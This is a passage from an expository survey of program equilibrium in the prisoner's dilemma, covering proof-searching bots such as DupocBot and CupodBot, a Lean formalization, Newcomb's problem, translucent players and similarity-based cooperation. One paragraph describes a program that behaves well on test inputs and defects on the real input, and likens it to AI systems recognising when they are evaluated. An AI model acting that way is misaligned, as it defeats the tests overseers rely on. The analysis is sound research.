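- For a particular k, the proof of L(k) is therefore only about log k characters longer than some constant. For large k that is less than √k, so Q(k) is true, and p(k) follows.

Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates. This is provable in S from the program's definition, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for all k, and by the theorem, p(k) is true for large k. Both programs then cooperate and each player gets 2. Neither program is exploitable, so the pair is in equilibrium.

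Two programs can cooperate without being identical or having the same limit. Critch calls a program fair, roughly, if it always cooperates when there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. Its search limit must include an allowance for the length of the opponent's code, because a proof about a program has to mention that program's code. Any two fair programs cooperate once both their limits are above some threshold. If the effort of checking a proof is proportional to its length, an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters, or about six million characters for a 1,000-character program.

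In July 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems for Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. The argument repeatedly relies on one length eventually exceeding another, and Levine now lists this "internal domination" among the things to establish for any specific proof system. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem for a fully specified system and checked the proof by computer.

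### How large k has to be

The theorem shows only that a threshold exists for two DupocBots, and nobody has calculated it. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so k must exceed the length of the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", but this is a very weak lower bound.

The effort needed to check proofs is one reason the threshold is hard to estimate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in their system, the effort of certifying a proof of length n is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This bound is enough for the theorem, because the argument certifies only proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. Ignoring all constants, though, k does not permanently overtake (log₂ k)¹⁶ until k is about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, since 16 is only an upper bound on the degree.

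Levine poses the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? A polynomial answer with explicit constants would give a proof length sufficient for cooperation, rather than showing only that one exists. Levine suggests starting with two simple programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest limit on proof length at which they cooperate.

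### CupodBot and CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues used the bounded theorem to work out several matches whose outcomes are easy to guess wrong. CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's default:

```
CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
       opponent(CupodBot(k)) = Defect:
        return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a short proof that its opponent defects. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. If "CupodBot defects against its copy" has a short proof, CupodBot finds it and defects. The bounded theorem therefore applies as before with the actions exchanged, and in both cases the programs take the action that requires a proof.

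CupodBot is also exploitable when k is small. With a limit of ten characters, it can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets −1.

CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") looks for a proof of the conditional statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two CIMCICs play each other, a short proof that both cooperate can be extended in a few lines to a proof of this conditional, which makes both cooperate. The bounded theorem then shows that they do cooperate. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other.

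Here are the outcomes for large k when the programs share the same limit, with Row's payoff first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| **CupodBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | undecided |
| **CIMCIC** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | undecided | 2, 2 |

Two CupodBots are not even in equilibrium, since either player could get 2 by switching to CooperateBot or 3 by switching to DupocBot.

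DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. It may defect against an opponent that would have cooperated, if the opponent's code is so tangled that no short proof shows this. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it rewards designers for writing programs that others can understand.

The results also extend to programs that randomise. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, and the probability is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

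Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could cooperate in the same way. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and each has inspected the other's rules and staff. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then be self-fulfilling, even though it is not a contract and adds no enforcement. Institutions that resemble CupodBot, however, may cooperate only because they do not understand each other well enough to predict defection, so opening their records could end their cooperation. The suggestion is an analogy, since company policies are not programs and nobody derives a company's behaviour from axioms.

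### Exchanging the two actions

In 2022, Critch and colleagues could only conjecture the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, except inside the proof checker. If the symmetry were perfect, the programs would take opposite actions, and DupocBot would be the one to defect because it never cooperates with a defector. But an ordinary proof system represents the two actions as particular strings or numbers, so a proof about one might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

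Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by designing a proof system, S, that treats the actions alike. S consists of PA, two extra constants that stand for the actions, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom in both orders. A proof's length is its number of symbols, with every symbol counted equally. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

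Duclaux and colleagues name each program by an expression that contains the two constants, so exchanging the constants turns the expression for DupocBot into the expression for CupodBot. A program's code number would not work as its name, because it is an ordinary number and the exchange would leave it unchanged. A sentence about DupocBot would then not become a sentence about CupodBot.

With these definitions, swapping cooperation and defection in both programs' code also swaps them in the actions the programs take. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the match is the same except that the two programs have traded places. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This holds for every k, because the argument does not depend on k being large.

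Both searches fail in this match. DupocBot defects, but S has no proof of this with at most k symbols. If it did, CupodBot would have found the proof and defected too. The result is a theorem about S, and the searches might not both fail in a system that needed more symbols to write one action than the other.

### An example that turned out to be wrong

Critch and colleagues also defined DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), an agent intended to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

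Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended to a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whatever the opponent does. If the original proof is short, DIMCID will find the extended one and defect. The bounded theorem then shows that such a short proof exists. DIMCID therefore behaves like DefectBot and gets 3 against CooperateBot. The result also settles another open problem by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID must defect against each other.

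CIMCIC uses a similar conditional but does not have this flaw. When CIMCIC defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is also true simply because the "if" part is false. But if CIMCIC found a proof of that conditional, it would cooperate, and because the proof system is sound, its opponent would cooperate too.

### The proofs in Lean

Mistakes like this are easy to make in self-referential arguments, which is one reason Duclaux and colleagues wrote the whole theory in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the Lean kernel checks every step. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

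The validity of a proof does not depend on who wrote it, because the kernel accepts only correct steps. A human still has to check that the definitions mean what they should, since a flawless proof about a badly defined program would be worthless. Duclaux and colleagues identify ten definitions on which all the results depend, including those of proof length, program codes and what it means to run a program. The formalization adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

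About 96,000 of the lines, more than half of the project, prove the degree-16 limit on the work needed to certify a proof. This theorem replaces Critch and colleagues' assumption that the work is proportional to the proof's length.

The finished library covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. It settles 69 of the pairs and leaves nine undecided.

### When a program has to prove that a search fails

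In the undecided matches, a program needs to prove that another program's search fails. A program takes its default action when it finds no proof of at most k symbols, so predicting that action requires proving that no such proof exists. A proof that checks every candidate would work, but it would be vastly longer than k symbols.

Sometimes a true outcome has no certificate within the length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its copy, and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

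In other matches nobody knows whether the certificate fits. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot:

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
       opponent = CupodBot(k):
        return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot plays DupocBot with the same limit k. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so S has no proof that it is. CupodTrollBot's search therefore fails for every k, and it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which means proving that CupodTrollBot's search of length k fails. If it can, both players get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

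A person can easily see that the two program texts differ, but DupocBot's proof needs more than that. If S contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including the false statement that DupocBot is CupodBot. DupocBot therefore has to rule out a contradiction short enough for CupodTrollBot to find. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds its proof for some large k, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n close to k.

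S proves Con(n) for each particular n, because only finitely many proofs are that short. But these proofs can't be kept as short as those for two DupocBots, where a single general proof covers every k and each case adds only the digits of k. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that if a system could prove its own consistency in general, it could prove Con(n) in about log n symbols by filling in n. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out that general proof, and a theorem by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák rules out any proof of Con(n) that short.

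The known lower and upper bounds on the length are far apart. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports that the shortest proof of Con(n) in PA has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0, and at most a polynomial number in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports an upper bound proportional to n for systems with finitely many axioms and a special rule of inference, but PA has infinitely many axioms. Even a proportional bound would not settle the match, because a proof of length 10n would be too long if proofs were limited to a length of about n.

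The polynomial limit suggests that DupocBot could cooperate if its own limit were a high enough power of k symbols and CupodTrollBot's were only k, because DupocBot should then be able to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. This proof could be much longer if the opponent searches in a stronger system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about the system formed by adding the axiom that it is consistent. An opponent using PA+1 would be such a case for a program that reasons in PA.

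The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, whose check on DefectBot needs PA+1 when proofs are unlimited. Duclaux and colleagues show that a bounded version exists by constructing one whose two searches share the limit k. But it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, only if its proofs that searches fail fit within k symbols. Both players get 2 if the proofs fit and 0 otherwise.

The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC is undecided for the same reason. Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the outcome in which CupodBot exploits CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues could not rule out any of the other three, but they reduced the choice between them to two questions, each about whether a particular proof fits within the length limit.

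### Why nobody runs the searches

Brute-force search is impractical for proofs of any useful length. The sample code of Critch and colleagues goes through strings built from a set of 100 printable characters. There are 10²⁰ such strings of length ten, so checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years, and even the simplest useful proofs are longer than ten characters.

The theorem does not depend on the order in which DupocBot searches through proofs. If both DupocBots happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots with a better search method could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, and posed this as an open problem. Trying a known proof first works only if the designers know roughly what the opponent will look like, so they must trade speed against the variety of programs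 DupocBot can cooperate with.

Duclaux and colleagues proved what each search would find if it ran to the end, rather than running the searches, which they consider computationally impractical. Their 69 settled outcomes are therefore mathematical facts about the programs, proved by people and AI agents outside the game. A program that had to act by a deadline would have to find its own proof in time, or receive one from its opponent and check it.

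## How probable the other's cooperation must be

FairBot and DupocBot cooperate only when they have a proof that the opponent cooperates too. Most agents cannot prove this about each other and have to act on probabilities. However probable the other player's cooperation is, cooperating is worthwhile only if defecting would lower that probability enough.

### The argument from similarity

The oldest argument for cooperating in a single encounter relies on the players being alike. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote Howard's account of it. Suppose both players, Row and Column, are completely rational and know everything about the situation, including each other's rationality. Row can then reason that Column is very similar and faces the same problem, so Column will reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum reach the same answer.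 Each will therefore get 2 if Row cooperates and 0 if Row defects, so Row should cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" and held that it applies whenever players know that they have similar cognitive abilities. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, gives a formal version in which the players predict each other perfectly. It works by eliminating outcomes in rounds:

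- Defecting guarantees a player at least 0. A player who foresaw getting −1 would defect instead, so neither outcome with a lone cooperator can be the one that both players foresee.
- Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Among these, cooperating guarantees 2 and defecting guarantees 0, so a player who foresaw mutual defection would cooperate instead. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome left.

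The second step works only if Column's choice would change along with Row's. The underlying assumption is that players know each other's strategies in every possible world. Fourny calls this "outrageously unrealistic", but adds that the players only have to *believe* they are perfect predictors.

Barasz and colleagues quote Ken Binmore's objection that a rational player must also be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. Binmore compares players who cannot do this to the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. He argues that rational play should include the ability to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

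The comparison with the two students has another weakness. The students agree because the sum has one right answer, which neither of them chooses. If the right answer to the dilemma is to defect, two perfect reasoners will both defect and each get 0. Their similarity implies that they will choose alike, but not that Row can choose for both of them.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about this last point mostly through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars, and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is usually right has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

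In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the same problem, "or rather, two Newcomb Problems side by side", one for each prisoner. With the payoffs used here, the correspondence is exact. Each player starts at −1, gains 3 if the other player cooperates, and gains 1 by defecting. The 3 points are like the million, because whether they are there depends on somebody else, and the 1 point is like the thousand, because the player can always take it. Cooperating therefore corresponds to taking one box.

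Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, quotes Lewis's claim and rejects it. The claim does need a qualification, because the payoff table doesn't specify how the two choices are related. Two strangers with nothing in common can be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they face Newcomb's problem only if each regards their own choice as good evidence of the other's.

The two main answers to the puzzle come from different theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by the results you should expect on learning that you have taken it. On this view you should take one box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause, so it favors taking both boxes, since your choice cannot change what is already in them. Lewis defends taking both in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. The title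 is the taunt that one-boxers, who usually end up richer, direct at two-boxers.

Leslie (1991) goes further than Lewis in the other direction. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which your exact double does whatever you do. If you throw a stone, your double throws one too. Leslie says that you "quasi-cause" your double's throw, and that this is as good as true causation for getting things done. Few pairs of agents are exact doubles, however, so the argument leaves open what to do about an opponent who is only fairly similar.

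*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2004) attributes the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to a confusion between two games: a single encounter, where taking both boxes is right, and an indefinitely repeated one, where taking one box is right. One-boxers may be applying a habit that serves them well in repeated dealings.

### A difference of one third

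Let p be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and let q be the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. If Row cooperates, Row's expected payoff is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

If Row defects, it is 3q. Cooperating is therefore better when 3p − 1 > 3q, or

p − q > 1/3.

The one third is the cost of cooperating, 1 point, divided by the benefit of the other player's cooperation, 3 points.

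| p | q | Row earns by cooperating | Row earns by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the first two rows of the table, Column has the same probability of cooperating if Row cooperates. In the first, Column is just as likely to cooperate if Row defects, so Row does better by defecting. In the second, defecting would make Column much less likely to cooperate, so Row does better by cooperating. In the third row, Row does better by defecting even though Column is certain to cooperate if Row does. In the last row, Row does better by cooperating, even with only a 40 percent chance that Column will reciprocate, because Column never cooperates with a defector.

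The same one third appears in the earlier conditions for stable cooperation. Against an epsilon-grounded FairBot, p − q is 1 − ε. In repeated play, the probability of another round corresponds to p − q.

The formula does not settle the dispute between the two decision theories, because they disagree about which probabilities to use. Suppose that Row and Column merely think alike and act in separate rooms. An evidential reasoner treats Row's choice as information about Column, and might put the probability that Column cooperates at 0.9 if Row cooperates and 0.2 if Row defects. A causal reasoner observes that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, uses the same probability in both cases, and defects.

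Evidential reasoning can favor cooperation even when the two agents are far from perfectly similar. If Column makes the same choice as Row with probability r, whatever Row chooses, then p is r and q is 1 − r, so an evidential reasoner in Row's position should cooperate when r is above 2/3. In Newcomb's problem, where the prize is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box, the two options are equally good for an evidential reasoner when the predictor is right 50.05 percent of the time.

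Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They give each pair of players a similarity value, the probability that if one player switched strategies, the other would make the same switch. At a similarity of 0, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. At 1, the players must choose the best outcome they can reach by acting identically. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 3 × (1 − similarity) instead of 2, so cooperation is stable when the similarity is at least 1/3. Above 1/3, mutual defection is no longer stable, because each player would expect to gain by switching to cooperation. The cutoff is 1/2 in the paper's version of the dilemma, which has different payoffs. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how language models reason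 and acknowledge that it assumes some evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist who regarded the similarity as mere correlation would defect however high it was.

The two theories agree when Row's choice affects what Column does. This can happen even in a single encounter if Column has some chance of finding out what Row will do.

### Plans that may leak

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm must discuss its decision privately with its board, but the decision may leak in time for the other firm to change its plan. Each firm expects the other to cooperate, by not suing, unless it learns of a planned lawsuit. Cooperation is then rational if the penalty multiplied by the probability of a leak exceeds the reward. With a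 penalty of 3 and a reward of 1, the firms are playing the dilemma used here with 2 subtracted from every payoff, and the probability of a leak must be above 1/3. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

They call such players *translucent*. The opaque players of standard game theory believe that changing their own strategy would not change anyone else's. Program equilibrium assumes that the players' programs are common knowledge, whereas a translucent player needs only a belief about how the others would respond.

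Rationality alone does not then determine the outcome. Suppose that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass prove that, if players can hold any beliefs about how others would respond to a switch, these assumptions rule out only the strategies that fail a repeated test. A strategy fails if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative, and the test is repeated on the strategies that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating passes because it can yield as much as 2, while defecting can yield as little as 0. Defecting also passes, since it can yield 3. If the players instead believe that nobody would respond to a switch, only defection remains.

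*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) adds the possibility that the other player would have defected anyway. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and believes that Column will cooperate with probability β. If Row switches to defecting, Row expects Column to notice with probability α and defect in response. Then p is β and q is (1 − α)β, so p − q = αβ, and Row should cooperate if αβ is at least 1/3. This requires a detection probability of about 0.37 when β is 0.9, and 2/3 when β is 0.5. If β is below 1/3, even certain detection gives Row no reason to cooperate, because αβ can't exceed β.

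The model explains why someone who intends to cooperate would not change their mind, but not where the intention comes from. Row's cooperation also depends on what Row believes, whether or not the belief is true. If Column could not detect anything, Row would still cooperate and score one point less than by defecting. Such a false belief could last a long time, because a player who never defects never learns what would have happened after a defection.

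Capraro and Halpern use such beliefs to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games played over computers, where there is nothing to detect. They suggest that people carry over expectations from everyday life, in which guilt can show on a person's face, though these expectations are arguably wrong in the laboratory. They cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 63 percent of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice and 90 percent defected when they did. This fits the model, because an opponent who has already chosen cannot respond to a change of plan. Another experiment found cooperation close to 80 percent when the benefit was ten times the cost, a ratio at which αβ only has to reach 0.1.

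This evidence also fits a rival model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off. That model predicts the same patterns as translucency across the social dilemmas that Capraro and Halpern examined. Capraro and Halpern leave measuring α, and checking that people really believe they are translucent, to future work.

### Cooperating with similar programs

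A credible signal of similarity can also make one player's action depend on the other's. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, which is far less information than the opponent's source code. The number might come from a mediator, or from evidence that the same code produced both policies.

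In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player. If Row submits 1/2 and Column submits 3/4, the gap is 1/4. Row then cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and Column cooperates if its error is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

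If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 2. Suppose Row tries to defect a little more often by lowering the threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. The gap grows to x. Row now cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, and Column with probability 1 − x. Row's expected payoff is

3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

so Row loses by the change. For every two points by which Row lowers the probability of its own cooperation, Column's falls by one. That is a dependence of 1/2, which is more than the necessary 1/3. Lowering the threshold further, or raising it above 1, also leaves Row with less than 2.

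These policies are not completely safe, and designers who want to cooperate still have to coordinate. Two players are in equilibrium if they use the same threshold between 0 and 1, but also if they use any two thresholds of 0 or below, in which case both always defect. If Row submits 1 and Column submits 1/2, Row cooperates half the time and Column never does, so Row's average payoff is −0.5 and Column's is 1.5.

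Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves, some measure of difference supports that outcome in equilibrium. The measure may be artificial, because it can count two policies as similar although they act differently. A second theorem gives conditions under which the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. It applies to symmetric games with additively separable payoffs, like this dilemma, and to measures of difference that treat the players alike, never rate a policy as closer to another policy than to its own copy, and give little information when the difference is large. Roughly, the payoffs are equal because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

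Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn such policies in a more complicated dilemma, where an action is a whole curve. A network cooperates more the closer its curve is to a fixed "cooperate" curve, and defects more the closer it is to a "defect" curve. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. They trained the two networks alternately, each to get the highest payoff it could against the other. The 26 runs that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26.

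In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately against exact copies of itself and against randomly generated networks, and learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random networks. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04.

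The first training stage was necessary because cooperating with similar policies benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same. Against any other opponent, a network does best by defecting, so it gains nothing by being the first to cooperate. Cooperation was almost complete at the end of the first stage but declined during the second. Oesterheld and colleagues note that practice against random networks may not prepare a policy for an opponent that has trained to be uncooperative. The payoffs also favoured cooperation more than those used here, because a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 5.

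The analysis avoids the dispute over Newcomb's problem by taking the point of view of the designers who submit the policies. A designer who submits a different policy changes the signal that the opponent's policy receives, and therefore what the opponent's policy does. This is ordinary causation, so a causal decision theorist can accept the result.

### A belief in place of the source code

A program might also receive some evidence about which program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief that assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. The belief depends on the program actually submitted but need not identify it. The model reduces to the original program game if the belief always identifies the opponent's program, and to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

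Each program in their model has a *caution level* between 0 and 1. It works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of their identity, and adds up the probabilities it assigns to them. It cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns probability 0.5 to its opponent being another DupocBot, 0.3 to CooperateBot and 0.2 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 and defects at 0.9.

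This rule makes DupocBot exploitable. In the example, the opponent may be DefectBot, in which case DupocBot gets −1. The stability of cooperation also depends on the probability of a suitable opponent falling if the opponent becomes less suitable. The caution level does not ensure this, because it sets only how high that probability must be.

Duclaux and colleagues make this precise with the term *undetectable deviation*. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they might submit, they could replace it with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they choose. If both players can do this, the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means only mutual defection.

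If Row's program cooperated in an equilibrium, Row could replace it with a program that defected but looked the same to Column's program. Column's program would receive the same belief and take the same action, so Row would gain a point, which means the original pair was not in equilibrium. In the earlier notation, p equals q, however confident Column's program is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in any such equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If only Row has them, Row defects. Column then defects too, because cooperating would yield −1, while submitting DefectBot guarantees at least 0.

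Testing a program may not remove the problem. If Column's program can observe only how Row's behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on the real input. Tests therefore deter defection only if Row's program cannot tell the real encounter from a test. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated.

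### How much transparency cooperation needed

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much a program has to learn about its opponent before cooperation becomes stable. They used a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate how the opponent treats simple programs such as CooperateBot and DefectBot. The program's beliefs about its opponent gave more probability to programs that resembled the real one. They defined resemblance in two alternative ways. The *behavioural* version counted how many of the eight opponents two programs treated differently. The *syntactic* version counted the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

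The transparency level is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief would remove on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. A level of 0.48 leaves 1.56 bits, about as much uncertainty as among three equally likely programs.

For both definitions, they varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. For each combination, they computed all the equilibria, including those in which players choose programs at random. They also simulated populations under replicator dynamics, starting from random mixtures of the eight programs. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, for the six highest caution levels.

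| Caution level | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At caution 0.8 with behavioural beliefs, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

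The kind of information mattered as well as the amount. Syntactic beliefs supported cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural ones when caution was 0.7 or less, but needed higher transparency when caution was 0.8 or 0.9. Two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty on average but leave different pairs of programs hard to tell apart. Confusing DupocBot with DefectBot does more harm than confusing it with another cooperative program.

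Below the thresholds, nearly all the simulated populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with behavioural beliefs, in three narrow ranges of transparency: 0.03 when caution was 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 when it was 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 when it was 0.9. In these ranges, the populations kept cycling among four programs, and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

These numbers apply to the eight programs in the library, and adding a ninth could break an equilibrium. They also depend on the outcomes of DupocBot's matches against two of the simulating programs. Those outcomes depend on whether a proof that a search fails can be short enough, which is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it cannot. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges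 of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always makes more cooperation possible.

The low thresholds are also less surprising given how the beliefs were constructed. At any transparency above 0, the real opponent is the most probable program in the belief, so a program that looked for the highest probability could identify its opponent exactly, even at a transparency of 0.01. The thresholds therefore measure how concentrated a belief has to be for programs that follow the caution rule. A program that made better use of its belief could cooperate safely with a less concentrated one.

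## Probabilistic belief in place of proof

Two FairBots cooperate because each can prove that the other will, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. Agents that rely on probabilities, and cooperate once they are confident enough that the other will, would need a similar guarantee that they reach that confidence.

Let B(x) be the statement that an agent's probability for x is above a fixed threshold c, such as 0.9. The obvious counterpart of FairBot, called the threshold FairBot here, cooperates if B(my opponent cooperates with me) is true.

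### Why Löb's argument fails for beliefs

Let F be the statement that the threshold FairBot cooperates with its copy. By the program's definition,

F ↔ B(F).

If both copies are certain that F is true, both cooperate, and if both are certain that F is false, both defect. Their belief is correct in either case. Löb's theorem rules out the second case for FairBot, but nothing rules it out here.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the rule that if x and "if x then y" are both provable, then y is provable too. The proof fails when provability is replaced by belief above a probability threshold, because such beliefs don't follow this rule. Suppose there are ten equally likely cases. In the first, x and y are both false. In the second, x is true and y is false. In the other eight, both are true. Then x has probability 0.9, and so does "if x then y", which is false only in the second case. But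 y has a probability of only 0.8.

If two beliefs each have probability above c, a conclusion that depends on both is guaranteed only a probability above 2c − 1. Combining two beliefs held above 0.8 therefore guarantees only 0.6, and combining two conclusions held above 0.6 guarantees only 0.2. A third such step gives a negative bound, which guarantees nothing. The proof of Löb's theorem needs several such steps, and every conclusion has to stay above the same threshold.

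Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that a version of Löb's theorem for beliefs would be false, so a cleverer proof would not help. Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove "if x is provable then x" only when it can prove x. But people can be confident that their opinion of x is accurate while thinking that x is very unlikely. Someone who is nearly sure that it won't snow in Cairo tomorrow can also be nearly sure that "if I am confident that it will snow, it will", because the "if" part is false.

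### Payor's lemma

A different result, due to James Payor, gives the same kind of cooperation with fewer assumptions. Payor's lemma states that if PA proves

□(□x → x) → x,

then PA proves x.

Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □x mean that x is provable. Demski calls □x *belief*, □x → x *reliability* (if x is provable, the group cooperates) and □(□x → x) *trust* (reliability is provable). If it can be proved that trust is enough to make the group cooperate, then the group cooperates.

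The proof has six steps:

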